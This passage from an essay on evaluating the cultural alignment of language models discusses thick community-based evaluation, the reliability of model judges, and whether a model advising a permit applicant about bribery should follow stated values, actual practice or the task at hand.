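One objection to behavioural data is that conduct reflects money, law and force as well as values. Someone who accepts two dollars to wait an hour may value time as much as anyone else but need the money. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), five models decided whether users from 193 countries should accept between $1 and $25 for a one-hour delay. GLM-5.2 accepted about $1.10 on average for users in Africa and $6.30 for those in Europe. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a country's average income explained more than 80 percent of the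 variation in these amounts. A measure of patience from studies of people explained less than 30 percent for every model.

Patience is different from the monetary value people place on an hour, so the weak relationship between them isn't necessarily a mistake. But a benchmark built on people's actual decisions to wait might reward a model mainly for knowing which countries are poor, and readers could easily mistake its score for a measure of cultural understanding.

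The objection matters less when the purpose is to predict behaviour. A driver who asks about the next checkpoint needs to know that officers expect money, whatever the reason. To support claims about values, researchers would need to compare people under similar constraints, such as households with similar incomes in two countries. Some constraints make such a comparison impossible. For example, a count of women drivers in Saudi Arabia before the state lifted its driving ban in 2018 would have shown only the effect of the law.

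Another objection is that the same act can mean different things. A purchase record may show that someone bought a Bible, but not whether it was for worship, a university course or a gift. Researchers can still use such records to forecast how many Bibles people buy, but they can't count buyers as believers. They can ask people to explain what they did, but then they are again relying partly on self-reports.

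Consent is a harder problem. Pope's location data came from Veraset, a company that supplies phone data without names. Removing names gives limited protection, because a record of a phone at the same house every night and the same mosque every Friday may still identify its owner. Lee and colleagues withheld individual records and the personas linked to them partly because of this risk, even though their sources were already public and anonymised.

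A benchmark could publish only national totals, which would protect people from its users but not from whoever collects the data. Asking volunteers to donate their records would ensure consent but make the sample less representative. For some practices, even volunteers would take a serious risk. A record of every payment at the checkpoints in Enugu would show how often drivers pay, but it would also document an offence by each driver and officer in it. Anonymous interviews may be the best evidence that researchers can responsibly collect there.

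## Fieldwork and evaluation by community members

Many anthropologists think that no amount of recorded behaviour can show what an act means, because an act counts as a bribe or a gift only under shared conventions.

Geertz (1973) made the argument in *The Interpretation of Cultures* with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys quickly close their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy makes the same movement to mock the wink. A camera would record the same movement each time. Ryle called a report of the movement alone a thin description. A thick description explains what the boy was doing and the conventions that let others recognise it.

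Geertz also gave a real case, from an informant's account of Morocco in 1912. Raiders robbed a Jewish trader called Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Cohen went into the raiders' territory with a Berber sheikh and armed men, and they seized the tribe's sheep, which a log of livestock movements would probably have listed as a theft. The tribe rode out to fight, but when they saw who had taken the animals, they negotiated and agreed to pay 500 sheep in damages. The French government had officially abolished the trade pact behind Cohen's claim, and French officers decided he was a spy, jailed him and took the sheep.

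Geertz thought researchers had to study behaviour, since people express meanings through what they do. He also rejected the idea that culture is something inside people's heads. If he is right, a questionnaire has the same problem as a camera, because an answer to an interviewer is also an act that someone has to interpret.

Swidler (1986), in *Culture in Action*, had a different reason to doubt that values explain conduct. She described culture as a "tool kit" of habits, skills and styles that people use to build ways of acting. In American surveys, poor young people said they valued education and intended to go to college, much as richer ones did. Swidler suggested that if one of them were asked why he wasn't taking the middle-class route to success, he might answer "Who, me?" He wants the result but doesn't know how people on that route talk, dress and judge how they are doing.

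Money and discrimination could also keep him off that route, and Swidler did not try to settle how much each matters. Her distinction is still useful for evaluating models. A model could reproduce this young man's survey answers exactly and then give him advice that depends on skills he has never had a chance to learn. Taarof, the Persian ritual politeness, is also a skill, because a passenger can agree that politeness matters without knowing when to insist on paying.

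### Asking for thick responses

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, want models to produce "thick outputs", responses that convey things like respect and hierarchy as well as correct information. They give three necessary conditions, which a request for an email to a Korean manager can illustrate:

- The model represents a limited context well enough for the intended use, such as Korean office correspondence instead of Korean culture as a whole.
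- It can express layers of meaning, for example through the right level of formality.
- Its response fits the cues in the prompt. A model that writes a very formal email when the user wants to invite a close colleague to lunch fails this condition, even if it meets the other two.

They conclude that cultural alignment is a property of individual interactions and not of models. To assess it, they recommend feedback from users of different backgrounds, repeated testing, and ethnographic study of people using AI in real settings. For example, an ethnographer might spend a few weeks in the Korean office and note which drafts employees send, which they rewrite, and why.

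The conclusion seems too strong. Every car accident happens on a particular trip, but insurers can still compare drivers by their accident rates. Developers could likewise compare models by how often their responses succeed, provided they sample realistic interactions.

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators make cultural assumptions even when a task seems to have nothing to do with culture. Emails to superiors in Korea often open with a remark about the season or the weather, but a test of email writing based on English examples wouldn't check for one. Language models can also get the social relationship wrong. When ChatGPT began replying informally in Korean, one user who had thought of it as an assistant felt a bit offended.

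Oh and colleagues want evaluators to examine their assumptions about which tasks matter, what counts as a good answer, and how people talk to a model. They propose that communities help choose the tasks and criteria. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 cultural benchmarks and makes similar recommendations. The recurring faults it identifies include treating countries as cultures and overlooking differences within them.

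### What community members notice

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, tried this kind of evaluation on AI-generated images. Eleven people from Sri Lanka, eleven from Pakistan and fifteen from India wrote prompts about their own cultures. They commented on the resulting images individually, then discussed them in workshops that lasted about four hours. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined, and sorted the participants' comments into five kinds:

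- Incorrectness: the image gets a physical object wrong. Sri Lankan participants could not get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, the country's tallest structure.
- Missingness: familiar things never appear. One Sri Lankan noticed that there were no post offices, railway stations or beaches.
- Specificity: the details belong to another group, such as a sari in the style of the wrong region.
- Coherence: the elements don't belong together. One image showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, which a participant said people never do.
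- Connotation: the image suggests something unwelcome. In the Pakistani images every man had a beard, which participants connected with Western stereotypes.

Standard metrics compare generated images with reference pictures, match keywords, or count skin tones and other visible characteristics. Qadri and colleagues think such methods can catch a badly drawn tower but not the other kinds of fault. A diversity measure might even reward the wrong thing. A participant from Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, said more women in hijabs would add no diversity there. She also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who aren't Muslim. The researchers did not run the standard metrics on these images, so the study doesn't measure how much the metrics would have missed.

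In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 members of five African communities to judge 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Seven models wrote the text. Participants marked the words and parts of images that influenced them, scored each story from 0 to 100, and explained their judgments in 15 focus groups.

Some stories contained plain errors. One recommended boiling *tuwo shinkafa* instead of frying it, although Hausa participants said they would not fry the dish in the first place. Another described a traditional Xhosa dance as a food. Other stories contained no errors but hardly any cultural detail. A Xhosa participant said one was a story that "anybody from any culture could narrate".

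### One story, a key and a reader

Suppose a health worker in Maputo, Mozambique, asks a model for a short story in Portuguese about a man's hospital check-up. The story below is invented, but the complaints about the hat and the grammar come from Xichangana participants in Ochieng and colleagues' study. The key has five yes-or-no questions about whether the story is in Portuguese, takes place in Maputo, mentions local food, shows respect for the doctor, and gets the city's geography right.

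| In the story | Key | Community reader |
|---|---|---|
| The Portuguese is fluent and full of gerunds | Pass | The narrator sounds Brazilian |
| The setting is a hospital in Maputo | Pass | The hospital could be anywhere |
| The man mentions matapa, a dish of cassava leaves | Pass | The dish has no connection to the rest of the story |
| He greets the doctor politely with his hat on | Pass | Wearing a hat in a consultation is disrespectful |
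| He walks home beside the Atlantic | Fail, because Maputo is on the Indian Ocean | May not notice |

The story scores 0.8 on the key. The reader might give it 25 out of 100, close to the average of 24.5 that Xichangana participants gave the real stories. The key detects the wrong ocean every time and applies the same standard to every model, but it misses the mistake about the hat because it only checks whether the man showed respect. The reader notices that mistake, and also that the sentences sound Brazilian even though they are grammatically correct.

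The key's author could add a question about hats and use it to test every later model. But a literal rule might also penalise a story in which the man puts his hat back on in the car park. Some objections are hard to turn into rules. When Qadri and colleagues asked participants to explain what was wrong with an image, several could say only that it had "a vibe" or "an energy".

A reader's judgment of a story is also testimony, and like a survey answer, it can reflect how the person thinks others should behave. The participant who objected to the hat said that nobody enters a hospital wearing one, which an observer at the entrance could check. Qadri, Ochieng and their colleagues collected opinions in workshops, focus groups and rating tasks, so their studies lack the observation that ethnographers would add.

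### Two models with the same score

In the largest study of this kind, *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues had native Arabic speakers rate six models' responses to 1,623 prompts on topics such as religion, family and politics. Three people rated each response from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and explained every rating in writing, which produced 29,214 judgments.

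Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, averaged 3.83, but the reasons for their low ratings were very different. For Gemini, 28 percent of the explanations cited a secular or Western framing and 6 percent cited errors of fact or scripture. For Fanar, 6 percent cited the framing and 29 percent cited errors, such as misquoted verses and invented sayings of the Prophet. A developer who saw only the averages would not know which problem to fix.

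Instructing Gemini to answer in line with Arab values raised its score from 3.92 to 4.57, as estimated by a scoring model that the researchers trained on the human ratings. This partly supports Orlowski and colleagues' point about interactions, since the same model can do much better or worse depending on its instructions.

### A repeatable version

Workshops are hard to repeat for every new model. Vo and Koyejo (2026) therefore tried to automate thick evaluation in *CURE*. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3, 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In the thin version, a model only judged whether something was acceptable. In the thick version, it also had to explain its answer or give advice. GPT-5 then scored each explanation from 0 to 1, using a different criterion for each dataset.

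| Dataset | What the explanation has to do | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd, stories about etiquette | Coverage: include every essential part of the reference norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| SpecNorm, scenarios about groups within countries | Specificity: give the group's norm instead of a general one | 0.39–0.58 |
| CASA, requests involving cultural symbols | Connotation: explain what the symbol means | 0.54–0.79 |
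| CultureBank, situations based on personal accounts | Coherence: connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

Vo and Koyejo conclude that thin tests overestimate cultural competence. The low scores for explanations support this, but the scores for judgments are mixed. Accuracy was usually higher in the thin version, while macro F1, which weights each answer category equally, was higher in the thick version, at 0.74 against 0.67. Having to explain an answer may have helped the models choose it.

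They also describe the four criteria as independent skills. But each score comes from a different dataset, so a model could score low on specificity and high on connotation partly because the items differed in difficulty.

The larger problem is that most of the test still depends on an answer key. An explanation gets credit for coverage only if it matches the norm in NormAd, which comes from a guide written for outsiders. An Egyptian reader might accept another explanation or reject the norm. CURE also uses "coherence" to mean whether an explanation makes the right connections, whereas Qadri and colleagues' participants used their knowledge of local life to decide whether the parts of an image belonged together. Geertz warned against making coherence the main test of a cultural description, because a swindler's story can be perfectly coherent.

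Three trained annotators checked 400 responses, and their ratings correlated with GPT-5's at 0.72 to 0.81. This is good evidence that GPT-5 applied the criteria much as trained people would. It doesn't show that people in the 145 countries SpecNorm covers would find the responses appropriate.

Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) built the benchmark in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* from indigenous Igbo sources, and native speakers verified it. They found that models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by pattern-matching, without understanding, and they recommend human evaluation as the standard. Most models already lacked cultural knowledge when answering in English. Switching to Igbo mainly made their language worse and their answers less suited to the situation.

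### Few readers, who disagree

Ochieng and colleagues had about four participants per community, all aged 18 to 44. No elders took part, although several complaints concerned respect. Qadri and colleagues reply that their kind of research doesn't aim to generalise. Readers elsewhere have to consider whether the findings transfer to their own setting. This is a good answer when the purpose is to find faults, because one Xhosa speaker can discover that a model has mistaken a dance for a food, but a poor one when the purpose is to learn how common such mistakes are or which of two models makes fewer.

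Adding participants would not settle who speaks for the community. In Pakistan, one participant thought images of women should show traditional dress because only a small minority dressed otherwise, while another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society". Altinisik and colleagues examined the 50 responses on which their raters disagreed most. Each had received both a 1 and a 5, so its average rating may not match anyone's opinion. Raters on both sides almost always gave coherent reasons, and they often disagreed over whether a response should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or present several views evenly.

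Discussion can help with some disagreements. Participants in the Pakistani workshop learned from each other that people in Skardu celebrate the festival of Nauroz with egg-breaking contests. One of them had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi. Discussion can fill gaps in what individuals know, though a confident speaker might also sway the group.

The labor and time these evaluations require are harder to reduce. Altinisik and colleagues' raters spent about 2,000 hours on six models, so rating one more model the same way would take roughly 340 hours. Ochieng and colleagues published their study in August 2026, when GPT-4.1, one of the models that wrote the stories, was more than a year old.

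Scores are also hard to compare between communities. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the others in English, and the Xichangana readers may have scored more strictly. Ochieng and colleagues warn against treating the low Xichangana average as a measure of how hard that culture is for models. Qadri and colleagues accept such limits and recommend combining thick evaluation with thin tests, which are better for checking physical facts.

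### Using models as interpreters

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, propose having language models do part of the interpreting. Social scientists often analyse texts with a coding scheme, written instructions for recognising a feature and scoring how strongly it is present. Experts normally have to design a new scheme for each study. Kommers and colleagues suggest that a model could write a scheme for each situation and apply it to far more material than people could read, while professional coders check a sample.

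The evidence so far is discouraging for unsupervised use. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) cites large evaluations in which models' annotations varied between runs and were less reliable than those of human coders. Ochieng and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5, score the same stories as the participants. For Luo stories, the models' scores correlated with the community's at 0.82 to 0.89. For Xhosa stories, the correlations were between 0.26 and 0.40, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With only about 40 stories per community, this test could miss a moderate relationship. The Xichangana result is clearer. The models rated those stories 35 to 45 points higher than the community did, which would have led a developer relying on the models to think the stories were reasonably good.

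Oh and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge applies its own cultural assumptions, which makes the evaluation circular. A model that fails to recognise a hat as out of place in a consulting room may write the scene and then approve it. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that automated interpretation could impose one way of seeing on many cultures and make that standardisation harder to notice. They also discuss the objection that measurement changes what it measures. For instance, writers who want a good score might start adding whatever details the judge rewards.

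Ochieng and colleagues propose testing a judge against each community before trusting it there. Based on their results, a developer might use one to screen Luo stories but would still need people to screen Xichangana ones. Altinisik and colleagues went further and trained their scoring model on community ratings. When they left one of the six models out of the training data, the predicted ratings for that model still correlated with the human ones at 0.74 on average. The scoring model makes it much cheaper to test a new release, but because it learned to predict the average of three people's ratings, it can't represent either side on the responses that divided them most sharply.

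## Which target is right when words and practice differ

Even if researchers could measure perfectly what people in a country approve of and what they do, they would still have to decide which of the two a model should follow. Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* opens with a culture in which many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Suppose a woman in such a country asks a chatbot how to get a permit for a food stall. The chatbot could give only the official procedure and fee, or it could add that clerks expect a bribe and say how much.

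*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. For the stallholder, these could all differ. She asks about the procedure, but her intention is to open before the holidays. She has paid clerks before, but might not have if she had known that refusing often works. It is in her interest to stay out of court, and she thinks bribery is wrong. Her community may disagree with her on any of this, and a survey-based benchmark contains only the community's answers.

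### Following stated values

The argument for following what people say they approve of has three premises:

1. What people say they approve of is what they endorse on reflection.
2. When they act differently, the cause is usually weakness or compulsion.
3. A model should help people live by what they endorse.

The model should therefore give the official procedure and advise against paying.

In some places, there is good evidence that people are compelled to pay bribes. Among Ghanaians who encountered bribery in the second half of 2025, 69.4 percent said officials had asked them for the payment, according to MyJoyOnline's *Police MTTD tops bribe chart as GSS data shows corruption pressures rising* (2026). The head of Ghana's statistics office concluded that "the pressure sits at the counter". But Cebu Daily News' *73% of Filipinos name ‘bribery’ most common form of corruption* quotes a pollster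 in the Philippines as saying that people there pay for permits simply to speed up the process. Someone who pays every year to save time, and doesn't regret it, is not acting out of weakness or compulsion. Peiffer (2015) argues in *Corruption and collective action* that corruption persists partly because it solves problems for the people who engage in it.

The premise that stated values are reflective is harder to defend, because a respondent who rates bribery on a ten-point scale in a few seconds has not necessarily reflected on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) also distinguishes judging something good of its kind from judging it good all things considered. Condemning bribery as a kind of act therefore doesn't settle whether a stallholder with rent due should pay a bribe. And the World Values Survey item is about *accepting* a bribe, not paying one, so responses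 to it may not show what people think the stallholder should do.

A defender can reply that these values do guide many people. UNODC's *Bribery becoming less accepted in Nigeria, says new report* states that over 70 percent of Nigerians whom officials asked for a bribe in 2023 refused at least once, and BusinessDay reports that 42 percent of refusals were due to normative concerns. A model that treats payment as normal could also make it more normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential view of norms as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations, and a chatbot that tells every applicant to expect to pay would add to those expectations.

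### Following practice

The opposing argument starts from the price of acting:

1. Condemning bribery in an interview costs nothing, while paying or refusing a clerk has real consequences.
2. Conduct is therefore better evidence of the standards people hold.
3. A model that insists on the stated standard holds the user to a rule that her neighbours don't apply to one another.
4. A model shouldn't do that.

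On this view, the model should tell the stallholder to do as others do and pay.

That conclusion depends on what others do. In Nigeria, 27 percent of people who dealt with an official in 2023 paid a bribe, according to TheWill's *Nigerian Public Officials Received N721bn Bribe In 2023*. The National Bureau of Statistics' *2023 Corruption in Nigeria* reports that about 56 percent of people had such contact, so only about 15 percent of all Nigerians paid. Afrobarometer's *Amid rising corruption, most Africans say they risk retaliation* is closer to the permit case and found that 31 percent of those who had sought a government document said they had to pay. These self-reported figures may be too low, but at face value they mean that a model following the majority would tell the stallholder not to pay. In Ghana, more than half of those who dealt with the traffic police in 2025 reported a gift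 or unofficial payment, so the same rule would lead to the opposite advice there.

Paying is also weak evidence of what people want. Suppose a permit takes 10 days when nobody pays. If a share *q* of applicants pay, those who don't pay wait 10 + 80*q* days. Those who do still wait only 10 days, but the bribe is as costly to them as another 20 days of waiting. Paying is the cheaper choice when

10 + 80*q* > 30

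which is true once more than a quarter of applicants pay. If everyone pays, each applicant bears a cost of 30. If nobody does, each bears a cost of 10. All of them would prefer an office without bribes, yet in the first situation every one of them pays. Bicchieri calls such preferences conditional. Gabriel cites a related technical problem: many different goals can explain the same behaviour, so a system that observes only the behaviour can't reliably tell which goal produced it.

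The premise about neighbours is stronger. The Encyclopedia describes one account on which norms exist to let people hold one another accountable. If nobody would blame the stallholder for paying, her community has no norm against it on that account, however strongly people condemn clerks. But researchers can't tell whom people blame from payment records or approval ratings, so they would have to ask separately.

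Even if nobody would blame her, that wouldn't mean the model should recommend paying. Gabriel points out that people's actions and beliefs can both be mistaken, so neither settles what anyone ought to do.

The best reply in favor of practice as the target is that applicants with the fewest connections lose the most when a model leaves out informal payments. People with relatives in the right office already know which clerk expects money and how much. A newcomer may have only the model to ask, and if it gives just the official procedure, she won't learn this. That is a good reason for a model to tell her about the payments, but not to recommend them.

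### Preferences that adapt to bad conditions

Sometimes people's words and conduct agree because both reflect preferences that have adjusted to what is available. Philosophers and economists call these adaptive preferences. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that a person who has had few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than someone raised in better circumstances. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists adaptation as one reason the preferences people reveal through their choices are not a sufficient target for alignment.

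The stallholder may never have seen an office that worked without bribes. If she has stopped wishing for one, she may pay without resentment and tell an interviewer that paying is acceptable. A model that matched both her answer and her conduct would still not reflect what she would want under better conditions.

Aligning with informed preferences is appealing because telling her that other offices issue permits without bribes might change her mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this is always enough. When an oppressive environment has changed what someone wants, the new preferences may be no better or worse informed than the old ones. Gabriel considers aligning with a person's objective interests instead, including health, security, education and a sense of self-worth, and thinks people disagree relatively little about these.

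Calling a preference adaptive can be a way to overrule the person who has it, so it is safer to treat possible adaptation as a reason to collect more evidence. Researchers could, for example, ask people who have used both kinds of office which they would choose again. Those people may differ from others in income or education, but they at least know both options.

### Letting the task decide

The third position doesn't choose between words and practice in general:

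1. Describing, advising and judging succeed under different conditions.
2. Neither stated values nor practice meets all of those conditions.
3. A model can usually tell which task a user wants.
4. The target should therefore depend on the task.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a similar view, arguing that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant should therefore act as a good assistant would, which means not presuming to know what the user wants, helping them make hard choices without pretending that one option is clearly best, and respecting other people's interests as well as the user's.

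| Request | Task | What a good answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "Do people here pay to get a permit?" | Describing | How often applicants pay, at which offices |
| "How can I get a permit this month?" | Advising | Her aims, the law, and what happens to people who pay or refuse |
| "Was my brother wrong to pay?" | Judging | A moral standard and the reasons for it |

Real requests are often less clear. "How do I get a permit?" could be a request for facts, a recommendation or both. Cheng and colleagues tested everyday norms with four kinds of request, including requests for recommendations, perspectives and explanations, and found that models broke norms at different rates depending on the kind. When a request is ambiguous, a model can answer in parts, giving the stallholder the official steps and fee, warning her that a clerk may ask for more, and telling her what has happened to people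 who refused.

Describing a common practice can also encourage it. Visitors littered more in a garage that was already littered, and in the invented permit office, a chatbot that convinced enough applicants that others pay bribes could push the share who pay above a quarter. The chatbot can counter this effect by also describing what happens to people who refuse or report bribes. UNODC reports that 38 percent of Nigerians who refused a bribe in 2023 suffered negative consequences, down from 49 percent in 2019. Only 8.6 percent of those who paid reported it to an official institution, but 45 percent of the reports led to a formal procedure, up from 16 percent. An applicant who knows these figures may be more willing to refuse than one who hears only that many people pay.

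The most serious objection is that "appropriate to the role" may hide the original dispute, because nobody can say what a good adviser tells the stallholder without taking some view of bribery. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people an AI system affects should negotiate its standards. Where those people have not reached agreement, they propose that developers could use standards the people *would* agree to, but someone still has to guess what those are.

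The third position is still the most convincing. On this view, a description should match the evidence about what happens, and the moral dispute is only about advice and judgment. It is also consistent with what is right in the other two arguments, since the stallholder needs to know what happens at the counter and may not want to take part in it.

### An official norm that most people privately reject

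Suppose the permit office requires a woman to bring a male relative. Nearly everyone complies and defends the rule in public, but in confidential interviews most people oppose it. Public statements and practice both support the rule, so only a model based on the confidential answers would reflect what most people think.

That model could still give dangerous advice. If the stallholder goes alone because most people privately agree with her, the clerk may turn her away and her neighbours may gossip, because each believes the others approve of the rule. She needs to know what the office requires, what people think others approve of, and what they think themselves. Knowing what people privately think can matter a great deal, as it did for the Saudi men who learned that most of their peers supported women working. But where the state punishes dissent, a model that publicises private opinion might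 put people at risk, and that opinion is hard to measure.

### A harmful custom that people defend

Stated values and practice can also agree on something harmful. Suppose most families in a region take their daughters out of school at twelve, and most say this is right, including mothers who left at the same age. A model that follows either stated values or practice would endorse the custom. Defenders of stated values could reply that the mothers approve because they have adapted to limited options, but then they would need a standard other than what people say.

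Gabriel argues that when a practice is oppressive or harmful to human life, developers may need to build limits into technology, even if a society widely supports the practice. He looks for those limits in human rights, which people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have justified in different ways. But he notes that rights to goods such as education have less support than rights not to suffer harm. He adds that human rights mainly govern what states owe to individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a chatbot.

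One argument for caution is that outsiders may call a custom harmful because it is unfamiliar. Existing ethical principles for AI don't remove this concern. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents in which the largest share came from private industry, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Models in Liang and colleagues' tests made the opposite error and described universal protections as local customs.

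Separating description from advice keeps the limits narrow. A researcher who asks why families take girls out of school should get an accurate account of the families' reasons, including those the families find persuasive. A father who asks for help persuading his daughter to leave school is asking for advice, and the model should give weight to her interest in staying.

### A community divided by age or sex

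Suppose that 70 percent of men and 20 percent of women support the rule about male relatives. In a sample with equal numbers of each, 45 percent support it, so a benchmark that uses the majority answer records the community as rejecting the rule. If men make up 70 percent of the sample, support rises to 55 percent and the answer reverses. Yao and colleagues similarly found that leaving out some groups within a country changed their estimates of that country's values.

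Better sampling would make the average more accurate, but it wouldn't show that the average is the right standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to a form of discrimination, a system trained on their majority judgment will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected by a harm, because this is fairer and because those people tend to know more about it. Here, that would mean listening mainly to women who need permits. In other disputes, each side may claim to be the most affected, and they would then also disagree about the weights.

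Practice can also differ between groups. UNODC reports that 39 percent of Nigerian men who dealt with officials encountered bribery, compared with 28 percent of women. So even a purely descriptive answer should depend on who is asking, if the model has that information.

### What each position asks of a benchmark

A benchmark for the permit case would need different data for each target.

| Target | Question to ask | Whom to ask | Perspective |
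|---|---|---|---|
| Stated values | If the clerk asks for money and refusing means a month's delay, may the applicant pay? | A representative sample, in private and with time to think | Their own considered view |
| Practice | The last time you applied, did the clerk ask for money, and what did you do? | Recent applicants at each office, with independent records where researchers can get them safely | What happened, not what should have |
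| Task: describing | How often do applicants pay, and what do people think others approve of? | Recent applicants and other residents | An informed observer |
| Task: advising | Which of these replies would have helped you, and what would have gone wrong? | Applicants who paid, applicants who refused, and people who know the law | Someone in the user's position |
| Task: judging | Did the applicant do wrong, and why? | A broad sample, with extra members of the groups that bear the consequences | Respondents' own moral judgment, reported by group |

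One argument for following practice is that people don't blame one another for paying. Anyone who makes this argument would also need to ask residents whether they would blame a neighbour who paid. If the right target depends on the task, a benchmark could include a request of each kind about the same permit and score the replies separately. An average over the three tasks could hide a model that correctly states how often applicants pay but advises every applicant to do so.
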